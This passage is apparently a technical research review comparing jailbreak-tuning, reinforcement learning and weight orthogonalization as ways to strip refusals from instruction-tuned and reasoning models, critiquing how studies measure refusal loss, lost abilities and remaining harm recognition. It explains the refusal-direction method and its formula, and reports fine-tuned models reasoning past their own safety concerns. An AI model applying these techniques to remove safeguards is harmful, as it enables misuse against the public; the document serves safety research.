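In the table's averages, however, jailbreak-tuning lowered the instruction-tuned models' refusal rate from 92.8% to 33.4%, a drop of 59 percentage points, and the reasoning models' rate from 55.3% to 28.4%, a drop of 27. The reasoning models' rate fell less because it started lower, and it ended slightly below that of the instruction-tuned models. Someone who uses an altered model encounters only the refusals that remain, so the reasoning models were no safer on this measure.

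For a model that refuses a share *b* of requests before an attack and a share *a* afterwards, the relative fall is

$$\frac{b - a}{b} = 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

Suppose that an attack leaves every model refusing 25% of requests. The relative drop in refusals would be 73% for a model that started at 93%, 55% for one that started at 55%, and 38% for one that started at 40%. The models would be equally unsafe after the attack, but the one with the weakest safety training would seem the hardest to alter. Such a common floor is plausible because a grader may count vague or broken answers as refusals even when the model is willing to help.

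Measuring the loss in percentage points doesn't solve the problem, because a model that starts with a low refusal rate can't lose many points. Absolute and relative losses can also rank the same models differently. After jailbreak-tuning, Qwen2.5 14B had lost more percentage points than the distilled Llama model (29.7 versus 23.7) but a smaller share of its initial refusals (37% versus 52%).

Weak starting safety also affects which refusals an attack has to remove. A model that refuses fewer than half of harmful requests probably refuses the most blatant ones, which may be the hardest refusals to remove. A fairer test would use only requests that both models refused before the attack. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this in one of their experiments on removing refusal directions, using 24 requests that all four of their reasoning models had refused. Halloran does not report results for individual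 requests, so nobody can redo the comparison this way from the published figures.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) faced the same problem when comparing five pairs of older and newer releases. The main measure was the refusal rate that remained after editing, but a newer model may refuse more before any editing, so Young also reported the results relative to the difference between the unaltered models. Young repeated some runs, and only one difference between an older and a newer release was clearly larger than the run-to-run variation. Halloran reports only one altered version per model and method, so differences of a few points between instruction-tuned and reasoning models shouldn't carry much weight.

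### Why Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept refusing

Qwen3-4B-Thinking started with a lower refusal rate than its instruction-tuned counterpart but ended with a higher one under both methods, so a low starting point can't explain its results. After orthogonalization it refused 70.6% of requests, while none of the other five models refused more than 38.7%. Most of the reasoning models' apparent resistance to orthogonalization comes from this model. Without it, their average refusal rate would be 26.4% instead of 41.1%, close to the 23.7% for the instruction-tuned models. The two distilled models also kept more refusals than their counterparts, by 16 and 4 points.

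One possible explanation is that the chain of thought restores refusals that the edit was supposed to remove. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested a related idea on the distilled Llama 8B model. They pushed its activations away from refusal while it responded to 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it, so the original reasoning had helped maintain the refusals.

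But when the model wrote a new chain of thought under the same influence, it complied with 94% of requests. This last condition is the closest to orthogonalization, which permanently changes the weights and so affects both the chain of thought and the answer. The experiment shows that reasoning can support a refusal, but it gives little reason to expect that it will in an orthogonalized model. Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed refusal directions from Qwen3-8B, a larger reasoning model from the same family, and its refusal rate fell from 60.0% to 8.5% or lower. Qwen3's reasoning models therefore don't all share the resistance seen in Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

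Qwen3-4B-Thinking may still have learned to object to harmful requests in its chain of thought, which Yang and colleagues' distilled model had not. In the HarmRLVR experiments, Qwen3-8B's chain of thought made a weak reinforcement learning attack less effective. Halloran's edit may also have missed the most important direction in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Halloran looked for the direction in the activations just before the reply begins, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the best place to look varies between reasoning models.

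The refusal test may also have exaggerated the refusals. On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions, the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored only 38.0%, compared with 86.8% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. Jailbreak-tuning greatly lowered this score in the other five models but barely changed it in this one, to 37.4%. Such a model should score much higher, so IFEval may have cut off its long replies or misread them. If the refusal test did the same, the grader could have counted unfinished replies as refusals. Jailbreak-tuning may have shortened the replies, which would fit the model's lower refusal rate after that attack. Halloran doesn't report reply lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

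After orthogonalization, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still refused some requests, but it was the most successful of all 18 original and altered models at writing jailbreak prompts against other models. The original version was already the best of the six unaltered models at this task, even though it refused 81.2% of direct harmful requests.

### Hallucination, helpfulness and misuse

Halloran also tested what the altered models could still do. Two tests measured hallucination (false or unsupported statements). TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and TofuEval checks summaries of long meetings for factual errors. Two misuse tests measured how often a model could write a successful jailbreak against another model and how often it gave useful help with requests for cyberattacks. The table averages the three models of each type.

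| Measure | Type | Original | After jailbreak-tuning | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on TruthfulQA | Instruction-tuned | 51% | 61% | 53% |
| Errors on TruthfulQA | Reasoning | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| Summaries with factual errors | Instruction-tuned | 40% | 81% | 36% |
| Summaries with factual errors | Reasoning | 29% | 70% | 29% |
| Successful jailbreaks of other models | Instruction-tuned | 50% | 61% | 62% |
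| Successful jailbreaks of other models | Reasoning | 62% | 46% | 72% |
| Help with cyberattack requests | Instruction-tuned | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Help with cyberattack requests | Reasoning | 77% | 77% | 86% |

Jailbreak-tuning made both types of model much less reliable. The share of summaries with errors rose by about 41 percentage points in the instruction-tuned models and 42 in the reasoning models. Halloran's relative figures, which combine the two hallucination tests, make the reasoning models look worse, with an average increase of 84% compared with 66% for the instruction-tuned models. This comparison is again distorted by different starting levels, because the reasoning models made fewer errors in their summaries before tuning.

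Halloran measured helpfulness with seven tests of school science, common sense, general knowledge and following instructions. Jailbreak-tuning lowered scores by an average of 16.1% for the instruction-tuned models and 10.7% for the reasoning models. Orthogonalization had a larger effect on the reasoning models, lowering their scores by 4.0%, compared with 0.3% for the instruction-tuned models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking again accounts for much of the difference after jailbreak-tuning. Its scores fell by only 2.8%, partly because its unusually low instruction-following score hardly changed, while those of the two distilled models fell by 14.3% and 14.9%.

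Instruction-tuned and reasoning models differ most clearly in writing jailbreaks. Jailbreak-tuning raised the average success rate of the instruction-tuned models from 50% to 61%, but lowered that of the reasoning models from 62% to 46%. Orthogonalization raised the average for both types. A model has to adapt its approach when a jailbreak fails, so the drop may mean that jailbreak-tuning damaged the reasoning models' ability to plan. But only two of the three reasoning models got worse, and the distilled Qwen model improved slightly.

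The cyberattack results are less informative. The grader judged that the original Llama 3.1 8B had helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, even though the model refused 98.4% of the StrongREJECT requests. An attack therefore had little room to raise the cyberattack score, which apparently doesn't depend much on the refusals that StrongREJECT measures.

Halloran concludes that orthogonalization is more dangerous than jailbreak-tuning because the resulting models remain more capable and hallucinate less. The results support this for the versions of the two methods that Halloran used. But the jailbreak-tuned models trained mostly on harmless text, and Halloran did not train a control model on that text alone. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the harmful examples and how much from the rest of the training.

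### How well the pairs match

Comparing two finished models can isolate the effect of reasoning training only if their training was otherwise the same. The two Qwen3 models come closest, since Alibaba released them in the same series and size. The Llama pair shares a base model, but the distilled model never had Meta's safety training, so the gap between 98.4% and 45.4% before any attack does not measure a loss of refusals in the distilled model.

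The third pair is more doubtful because Halloran lists its instruction-tuned member as "Qwen2.5-14B", the name of Alibaba's base model. If Halloran used that model, the pair compares a base model with a reasoning model made from it. Its instruction-following score of 54.6% also suggests a base model, since the two clearly instruction-tuned models scored 79.9% and 86.8%. Its refusal rate of 80.5% seems high for a base model, but a grader can mistake a failure to answer for a refusal.

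Excluding this pair reverses the order of the average refusal rates after jailbreak-tuning, to 24.8% for the instruction-tuned models and 28.3% for the reasoning models. The evidence therefore does not seem to show a clear difference between the two types after this attack.

Halloran also used the same training settings for all six models, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that made each model most harmful. Qwen2.5 14B still refused half of the requests after jailbreak-tuning, and other settings might have removed many more refusals. Hossain and colleagues also found that a larger set of harmful examples made Llama 3.1 8B more harmful but could reduce its abilities. Different data or settings could therefore change both sides of Halloran's comparison.

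It is also unclear whether Halloran added jailbreaks to the test requests. If not, the refusal rates after jailbreak-tuning are higher than an attacker who added the jailbreak would face, and orthogonalization had an advantage because it needs no special prompt.

The most important gap for reasoning models is that no test requires long reasoning. Halloran ran six of the seven helpfulness tests without the models' chat format. In their standard form, these tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a few listed answers, so the model doesn't write a chain of thought. A reasoning model could lose much of its ability to solve hard math or science problems and still keep its scores.

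Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their four reasoning models on difficult problems after removing the models' refusal directions. Scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a collection of hard reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms. This suggests that Halloran's average loss of 4.0% understates how much orthogonalization reduces a reasoning model's performance, although the two studies used mostly different models and somewhat different ways of finding the direction.

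### From 2% to 96% in a distilled model

Xu and colleagues at the University of Bristol used LoRA to fine-tune the same distilled Llama 8B model on harmful requests and compliant answers. They did the same to Mistral-7B, an older instruction-tuned model. On 100 other harmful requests, the distilled model's attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%, and Mistral's rose from 8% to 78%.

They also read the distilled model's chains of thought. Before fine-tuning, the model usually recognised early that a request was harmful, then looked for a way to decline or suggest something safer. Sometimes it began to work on the request but later changed course. A few of these chains contained harmful details even though the final answer was a refusal. After fine-tuning, the model rarely considered safety, and when it did, it overrode the concern in later steps. Sometimes it gave itself a professional role,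 such as biomedical researcher or security expert, and reasoned from that role. Yong and Bach found similar excuses in models trained only on harmless reasoning problems.

Xu and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes a fine-tuned model more dangerous, because the model can break a request into parts and work out the background knowledge it needs. They observed that Mistral often misunderstood requests that required specialised knowledge and gave largely irrelevant answers. This was the main reason its success rate was no higher than 78%.

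That explanation is about ability rather than refusals, and Mistral may have been just as willing to comply. The two models have different developers and base models, so Mistral's weaker answers may have come from its age or pretraining rather than its lack of a chain of thought. Testing the distilled model with its chain of thought switched off, or comparing it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, would have been more informative.

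With 100 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 90% to 98% for the distilled model and 69% to 85% for Mistral, so the gap between the final scores is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The starting scores of 2% and 8% are too close to show that either model was safer. The grading may have widened the gap in final scores. Xu and colleagues reviewed every reply by hand because their automatic grader had missed many harmful answers. They removed replies in which the reasoning model had failed to understand the question, but they seem to have counted Mistral's irrelevant answers as failed attacks.

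### One model with many starting levels

A starting attack success rate of 2% is hard to reconcile with other studies of the same distilled model. Halloran found that it refused fewer than half of the StrongREJECT requests. Zhang and colleagues found that it fully refused only a quarter of the unsafe questions in one collection but half of those in another. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that the distilled model refused almost as often (59.4%) as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (60.7%) on a Chinese-language test. Halloran, however, found a gap of 53 points between the two models.

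| Study | Requests | Result before any alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100 harmful requests in six categories | 2% harmful answers |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 requests from JailbreakBench | 0% compliance |
| *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* | Chinese-language risk questions | 59.4% refused |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful requests from real chatbot users | 53.2% fully refused |
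| Jiang and colleagues | StrongREJECT | 46.6% safe in both reasoning and answer |
| Halloran | StrongREJECT | 45.4% refused |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Mixture of harmful and borderline requests | 38.7% refused |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unsafe questions from XSTest | 24.5% fully refused |

This is partly because some studies count refusals and others count harmful answers. An answer that discusses a harmful topic in general terms and adds warnings may count as neither. Even refusals are hard to identify in this model. When Yang and colleagues labelled 50 of its replies by hand, a search for standard refusal phrases found only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier found 84%.

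Measured safety also depends on whether the chain of thought is graded along with the answer. Across the R1 family, 22.4% of the StrongREJECT replies that Jiang and colleagues graded had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. If the same share applied to the distilled Llama model, grading only the answers would raise its share of safe replies from 46.6% to about 69%. Xu and colleagues noticed harmful details in the reasoning behind some refusals but still counted those replies as refusals.

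About 31% of the answers would still be unsafe by this estimate, close to the 29.0% that HarmRLVR found with a strict grader. If the true rate on Xu and colleagues' requests were that high, chance alone would almost never produce only two harmful answers out of 100. The remaining difference must come from the requests, the grading, the removal of invalid replies, or some combination of these. The choice of requests probably matters a great deal, since Zhang and colleagues' own two figures for full refusals differ by almost 29 points. Yang and colleagues' 0% result also shows that this model can refuse a large set of blatant requests, though they may have selected requests that it refused.

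The comparisons are also uncertain because measured safety can depend on how many replies are sampled per request. Jiang and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 60 StrongREJECT requests. On average, 47.7% of the distilled Llama model's replies were safe, but all five replies were safe for only 18.3% of the requests.

These differences explain much of why the distilled Llama model looks exceptionally fragile in Xu and colleagues' test and fairly resistant in Halloran's. In Xu and colleagues' test, the model refused almost every request before the attack, and its attack success rate rose by 94 points. In Halloran's test, it already answered 54.6% of the requests, so that share could rise by at most 45 points, and jailbreak-tuning raised it by 24. The attacks were not identical, but the starting levels alone would have produced a large difference.

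### Attack data with and without reasoning

The harmful examples used to fine-tune a reasoning model can include a chain of thought before the answer or just the answer. Halloran's jailbreak-tuning and Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning followed earlier attacks that used ordinary requests and answers. Training on answers without a chain of thought can teach a model both to comply and to stop reasoning.

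In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) showed that harmless data can have this second effect. They fine-tuned four reasoning models, including the distilled Llama 8B, on chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate chain of thought. The share of replies with a complete chain of thought often fell sharply during training. In several cases, the models were still about as accurate as before when they did produce one.

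Scores on final answers can hide this change. If a model reasons in a share *v* of its replies, its overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = v \cdot a_{\text{reasoning}} + (1 - v) \cdot a_{\text{direct}}$$

where the two values of *a* are its accuracy with and without a chain of thought. Suppose that fine-tuning reduces *v* from 90% to 20%. On an easy test where the model gets 80% with reasoning and 75% without, its overall score drops only from 79.5% to 76%. On a hard test where it gets 60% with reasoning and 15% without, the score drops from 55.5% to 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why easy tests are a poor check on an altered reasoning model.

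Twist and colleagues limited the problem in ordinary fine-tuning by excluding the missing reasoning from the training loss, so the model wasn't rewarded for leaving it out. The effect therefore depends on how the developer formats and scores the data, not just on whether it lacks written reasoning. It also develops gradually. This may be why the model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned still wrote long chains of thought, while the supervised attack in HarmRLVR produced empty ones. Halloran doesn't report whether the jailbreak-tuned reasoning models still reasoned. If they often didn't, that could explain why two of them became so much worse at writing jailbreaks.

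*Stealth Fine-Tuning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful training data with and without reasoning. The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model that accepts images as well as text. Two of the attacks used the same harmful examples, one with answers only and the other with chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. A third used different examples, with reasoning from the Qwen model itself. The table shows the attack success rate and the accuracy on four harmless tests.

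| Measure | Original | Answers only | With R1's reasoning | With the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.0% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.1% | 49.9% | 53.6% | 56.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Mathematics with images | 61.1% | 45.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| University subjects with images | 42.0% | 42.2% | 41.2% | 44.7% |

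Adding R1's reasoning to the same examples raised the attack success rate by about seven points and roughly halved the average loss on the harmless tests, from 5.8 points to 2.9. Answers-only training lowered the model's score by 16 points on mathematics with images but by almost nothing on grade-school mathematics, which fits the idea that a loss of reasoning can go undetected on easier tests. In one example, the model trained on answers alone wrote no chain of thought for a problem from the university-level test.

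Training with the model's own reasoning preserved its average score. This agrees with the finding from reinforcement learning that training on text close to a model's usual output tends to change the model less. But this third attack also used other examples and gave some of them less weight, so the source of the reasoning was not the only difference.

The effect was stronger in a smaller test on 100 mathematics questions. Accuracy fell from 84% to 41% when Yu and colleagues removed the reasoning from their training data, but only to 79% when they kept it and weighted every example equally. The KL divergence from the original model was 140 without the reasoning and 47 with it. The published results for their full method list an accuracy of 65.2% and an attack success rate of 89.0%, but these figures may have been swapped, because 65.2% matches the attack success rate in the main experiment.

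The large losses did not appear in every model. When Yu and colleagues applied the answers-only attack to two other reasoning models that accept images, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points in each. Reasoning text in the training data can therefore greatly affect what a model retains, but how much depends on the model and the test. It seems to matter less for removing refusals, since answers alone made Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking comply with more than half of the harmful requests.

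## What each method changes inside the model and in its other abilities

Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and weight orthogonalization can each make a model answer almost every harmful request, but they affect its internals and other abilities differently. When Kabir and Tiganj applied each method to two instruction-tuned models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the models' abilities the most and caused the largest internal changes. The models trained with reinforcement learning could still judge which requests were harmful.

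### The refusal direction

Researchers treat a layer's activations, typically several thousand numbers, as a point in a space with as many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 instruction-tuned models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless requests through each model, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

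$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a vector from the harmless average to the harmful one. The researchers computed many such vectors in each model. The refusal direction is the one they kept because it controlled refusals best with the fewest side effects.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals, though Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

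An invented model with only two numbers in its activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose that harmful requests average (5, 5) and harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives a direction of length 1, written r̂, which is (0.6, 0.8). To remove this direction from an activation *x*, the researcher measures how far *x* extends along it and subtracts that part:

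$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

The harmful average extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along the direction, and the harmless average extends 2 units. Subtracting these parts moves both averages to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the difference between them. Other information remains, so a request at (6, 3) moves to (2.4, −1.8) and is still distinct from the averages.

### Removing the direction from the weights

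Weight orthogonalization applies the same subtraction to the model's weight matrices:

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}} W$$

Each column of *W* is a pattern that a layer can add to the activations. The edit removes the part of each column that lies along r̂, so the layer can't add anything in that direction, whatever its input. This has the same effect as removing the direction from the activations every time the model runs. The method requires no training and no examples of harmful answers.

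The invented model loses one of its two dimensions, but a model with 4,096 dimensions would also lose only one. This helps explain why Arditi and colleagues found so little damage. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.9% on the MMLU exam before the edit and 79.8% after it, and its grade-school mathematics score fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. Across the models, nearly all changes on such tests were small enough to be due to chance.

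TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was an exception, with the largest model in each family losing between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss, so editing refusals could plausibly change the answers. Losses on other tests were small, but they may be larger in reasoning models, since Halloran's orthogonalized reasoning models lost more ability than the instruction-tuned ones.

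The edit also did not remove every refusal. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to 22.6% with its default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The corresponding Qwen model gave harmful answers to more than 70% either way. The Llama 2 result suggests that the model could still refuse through some other mechanism, but the system prompt offers little protection because anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

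### More than one direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven groups of requests that a model may decline, including requests that are harmful, lack necessary information or ask for things the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

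Removing one direction therefore leaves much of another. If two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity *c*, removing the first shortens the second to

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

which is 87% of its original length when *c* is 0.5. In the experiments, removing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated safety refusals. But the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups that had nothing to do with safety. A direction calculated from all eleven groups together suppressed refusals much more broadly.

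Adding any of the eleven directions, however, made the models refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have distinct features. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cone-shaped families of infinitely many directions, all of which can control refusals. Removing one direction can therefore miss others, which may partly explain why Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept refusing after Halloran orthogonalized it.

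If one part of a model were responsible for safety alone, a developer could protect that part while someone else fine-tuned the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two, and compared the new weight changes with those directions.

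Keeping only the part of a change along the main safety directions preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than keeping an equally large random part. When the researchers removed that part from a model trained on the mixture, harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, and the model lost more of its mathematical ability. Any change along the safety directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour. Harmful and harmless requests also activated overlapping parts of the models.

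These results are compatible with a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction can stop a model from refusing. This can be true even if that direction leaves out some of what the model learned about safety and includes unrelated things. Ponkshe and colleagues instead compared broad sets of directions that account for most of the variation, which could easily miss one narrow direction that matters a great deal for refusals.

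### Recognising harm and refusing

Refusing a harmful request involves two partly separate steps, recognising that it is harmful and declining it. *Minionese* describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just after it, before the reply begins. Some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

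*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports a similar split between attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some heads in the early layers, but others in the middle layers still responded to the harmful content. Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models also had nearly unrelated directions for compliance and perceived harm. None of these experiments involved harmful fine-tuning, which changes the weights and could in principle damage the model's ability to recognize harm too.

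### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The chat version of Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. When the researchers made the base version, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for the base version of Gemma 7B dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can therefore look almost as safe as a safety-trained one if its replies start with a refusal, because it learned in pretraining how refusals usually continue.

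They also compared the safety-trained and base versions one token at a time as both processed the same harmful answers. For the token at position *k*, the difference is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where *x* is the request and *y* with the subscript is the part of the answer before position *k*. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model tended to continue it much as the base model would.

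Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't usually start them with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one.

This finding implies that harmful fine-tuning should change the first tokens most and need very little training. Qi and colleagues confirmed both predictions by fine-tuning Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments. The first tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and their probabilities changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This is direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning removes refusals largely by changing how replies begin. It also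 suggests that removing refusals need not reduce the model's abilities much, because most of its behavior after those first words can stay the same.

The depth of safety training can vary. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training reduced the probability of unsafe text about three times as much as the standard form. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the reduction was still 2.7 times as large. Models may also detect harm at points where they no longer act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations at this marker clearly indicated that the text was harmful, and the signal grew stronger as the reply got longer.

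Qi and colleagues studied models that answer directly. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought first, so its refusal may come thousands of tokens later. Their result therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning a reasoning model mainly changes the start of the reasoning, the start of the answer, or both.

### Three altered versions of two models

Kabir and Tiganj started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three methods brought both models close to the maximum harmfulness rating of 5 on the two main sets of requests. The table shows the models' results on other tests, from the revised version of the study.

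| Test | Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | Orthogonalization | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.7% | 74.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 2.4% |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| Hard mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 13.8% | 15.8% | 0.6% |
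| Writing code | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.4% | 84.1% | 84.8% | 71.3% |
| Writing code | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% | 24.9% |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 23.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 45.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 45.0% | 50.8% | 41.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage in every row. The supervised Llama model scored zero for writing code, which suggests that it no longer produced usable programs. Faulty formatting can't explain all of its losses, because its score on easy science questions also fell, from 73.9% to 42.4%, in a test that compares the probabilities of listed answers and doesn't require the model to write anything.

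The other two methods also hurt performance, though the declines were smaller and less consistent. Reinforcement learning lowered Llama's score on a test of social bias from 64.1% to 49.1%. Orthogonalization lowered Qwen's score on a test of toxic language from 83.4% to 68.4%, but had little effect on Llama's.

The models also differed more in harmfulness than their ratings did. The supervised Llama complied with 46.0% of a separate set of harmful requests, compared with 77.6% for the orthogonalized Llama and 80.7% for the Llama trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised Llama's damaged abilities may have kept it from giving answers that counted as compliance. When answers also had to pass a validity check, the orthogonalized Qwen succeeded on 53.8% of requests, about as often as the supervised Qwen. The orthogonalized Llama succeeded on 60.0%, far more often than the supervised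 Llama but less often than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

The orthogonalized models made up information less often than the models from the two training methods, which did so almost every time they were asked about things that don't exist. The orthogonalized Llama did so in 12.5% of cases, slightly less often than the original Llama, and the orthogonalized Qwen in 75.5%, more often than the original Qwen. Kabir and Tiganj then gave the models from reinforcement learning a little more training, rewarding them for admitting what they could not do. The rate fell to 2.0% for Llama and 78.8% for Qwen, but both models still complied with about three quarters of the harmful requests, so recognising limits and refusing harmful requests are evidently separate behaviours.

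### Which models still recognise harmful requests

Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the altered models could recognize harmful requests by asking them to judge the requests without answering them. The models rated how far each request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. The researchers took the ratings from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, so a badly formatted reply could not distort the ratings.

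The models trained with reinforcement learning rated requests nearly the same as the original models did, even though they complied with those requests when asked directly. The supervised models' ratings collapsed. Among the orthogonalized models, Llama judged requests almost as well as before, while Qwen got noticeably worse.

Both models trained with reinforcement learning became much less harmful when told to reflect on safety before answering. The supervised Qwen model barely changed, with its harmfulness rating falling from 4.8 to 4.1. The first version of the study, from April 2026, showed a similar contrast for Qwen. The instruction lowered the rating from 4.99 to 1.53 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 4.54 to 4.29 for the supervised model.

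Kabir and Tiganj conclude that supervised models hardly respond to such a prompt, but their figures for Llama don't support this. The supervised Llama's harmfulness rating fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than that of the version trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised model may have recovered some caution, or the longer prompt may have led a damaged model to write useless replies. The rating alone can't show which explanation is right. The evidence for a contrast between the two methods therefore comes from one model, Qwen.

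Asking altered models about their own safety did not work as a test. Most versions of Qwen rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. Several altered versions of Llama rated themselves more likely to comply than a typical assistant, but so did the unaltered Llama.

### Internal similarity and repair

Kabir and Tiganj also compared each altered model's activations with those of its original. They used two measures of how similarly the two models represent the same set of prompts. Similarity is lower when prompts that are close together in one model's activations are far apart in the other's.

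Supervised fine-tuning changed this arrangement most, in both model families and across the layers. The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals and diverged mainly in the later layers. The orthogonalized Qwen followed a similar pattern, but the orthogonalized Llama began to diverge much earlier. The size of these changes only partly matches the loss of ability, because the orthogonalized Llama often performed as well as the original.

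Next, the researchers tested whether they could bring back refusals by restoring the refusal direction. They measured how far the original model's activation extended along the direction for a given request, and moved the altered model's activation towards that value:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{altered}})\,\hat{r}$$

Here *h* is the altered model's activation, each α is the extent along the refusal direction, and λ is the strength of the repair. In the two-number example, the harmful average was at (5, 5) and extended 7 units along the direction. Orthogonalization moved it to (0.8, −0.6), where its extent is zero. Adding back 7 units returns it to (5, 5).

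Suppose instead that supervised fine-tuning had moved the same point to (−2, 4), where its extent is 2. Adding the missing 5 units gives (1, 8). The extent is 7 again, but the point is still far from (5, 5) because fine-tuning also moved it in the other dimension.

The real models broadly behaved this way. The repair restored refusals well after orthogonalization, partly after reinforcement learning, and hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning. Its success after orthogonalization is unsurprising because it put back what the edit had removed. The reinforcement learning result is more informative because those models had kept much of their original activity along the refusal direction but complied anyway. The training must therefore also have changed how the rest of the model responded to that activity. The repair is useful for studying the models but impractical as a defence, because it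 needs the original model's activations for each request.

### How much ability supervised fine-tuning costs

The first version of Kabir and Tiganj's study reported that supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K score from 71.3% to 9.1%. The revised version reports a drop from 83.8% to 74.6% and does not explain why the figures changed. In HarmRLVR, Liu and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 87.7%.

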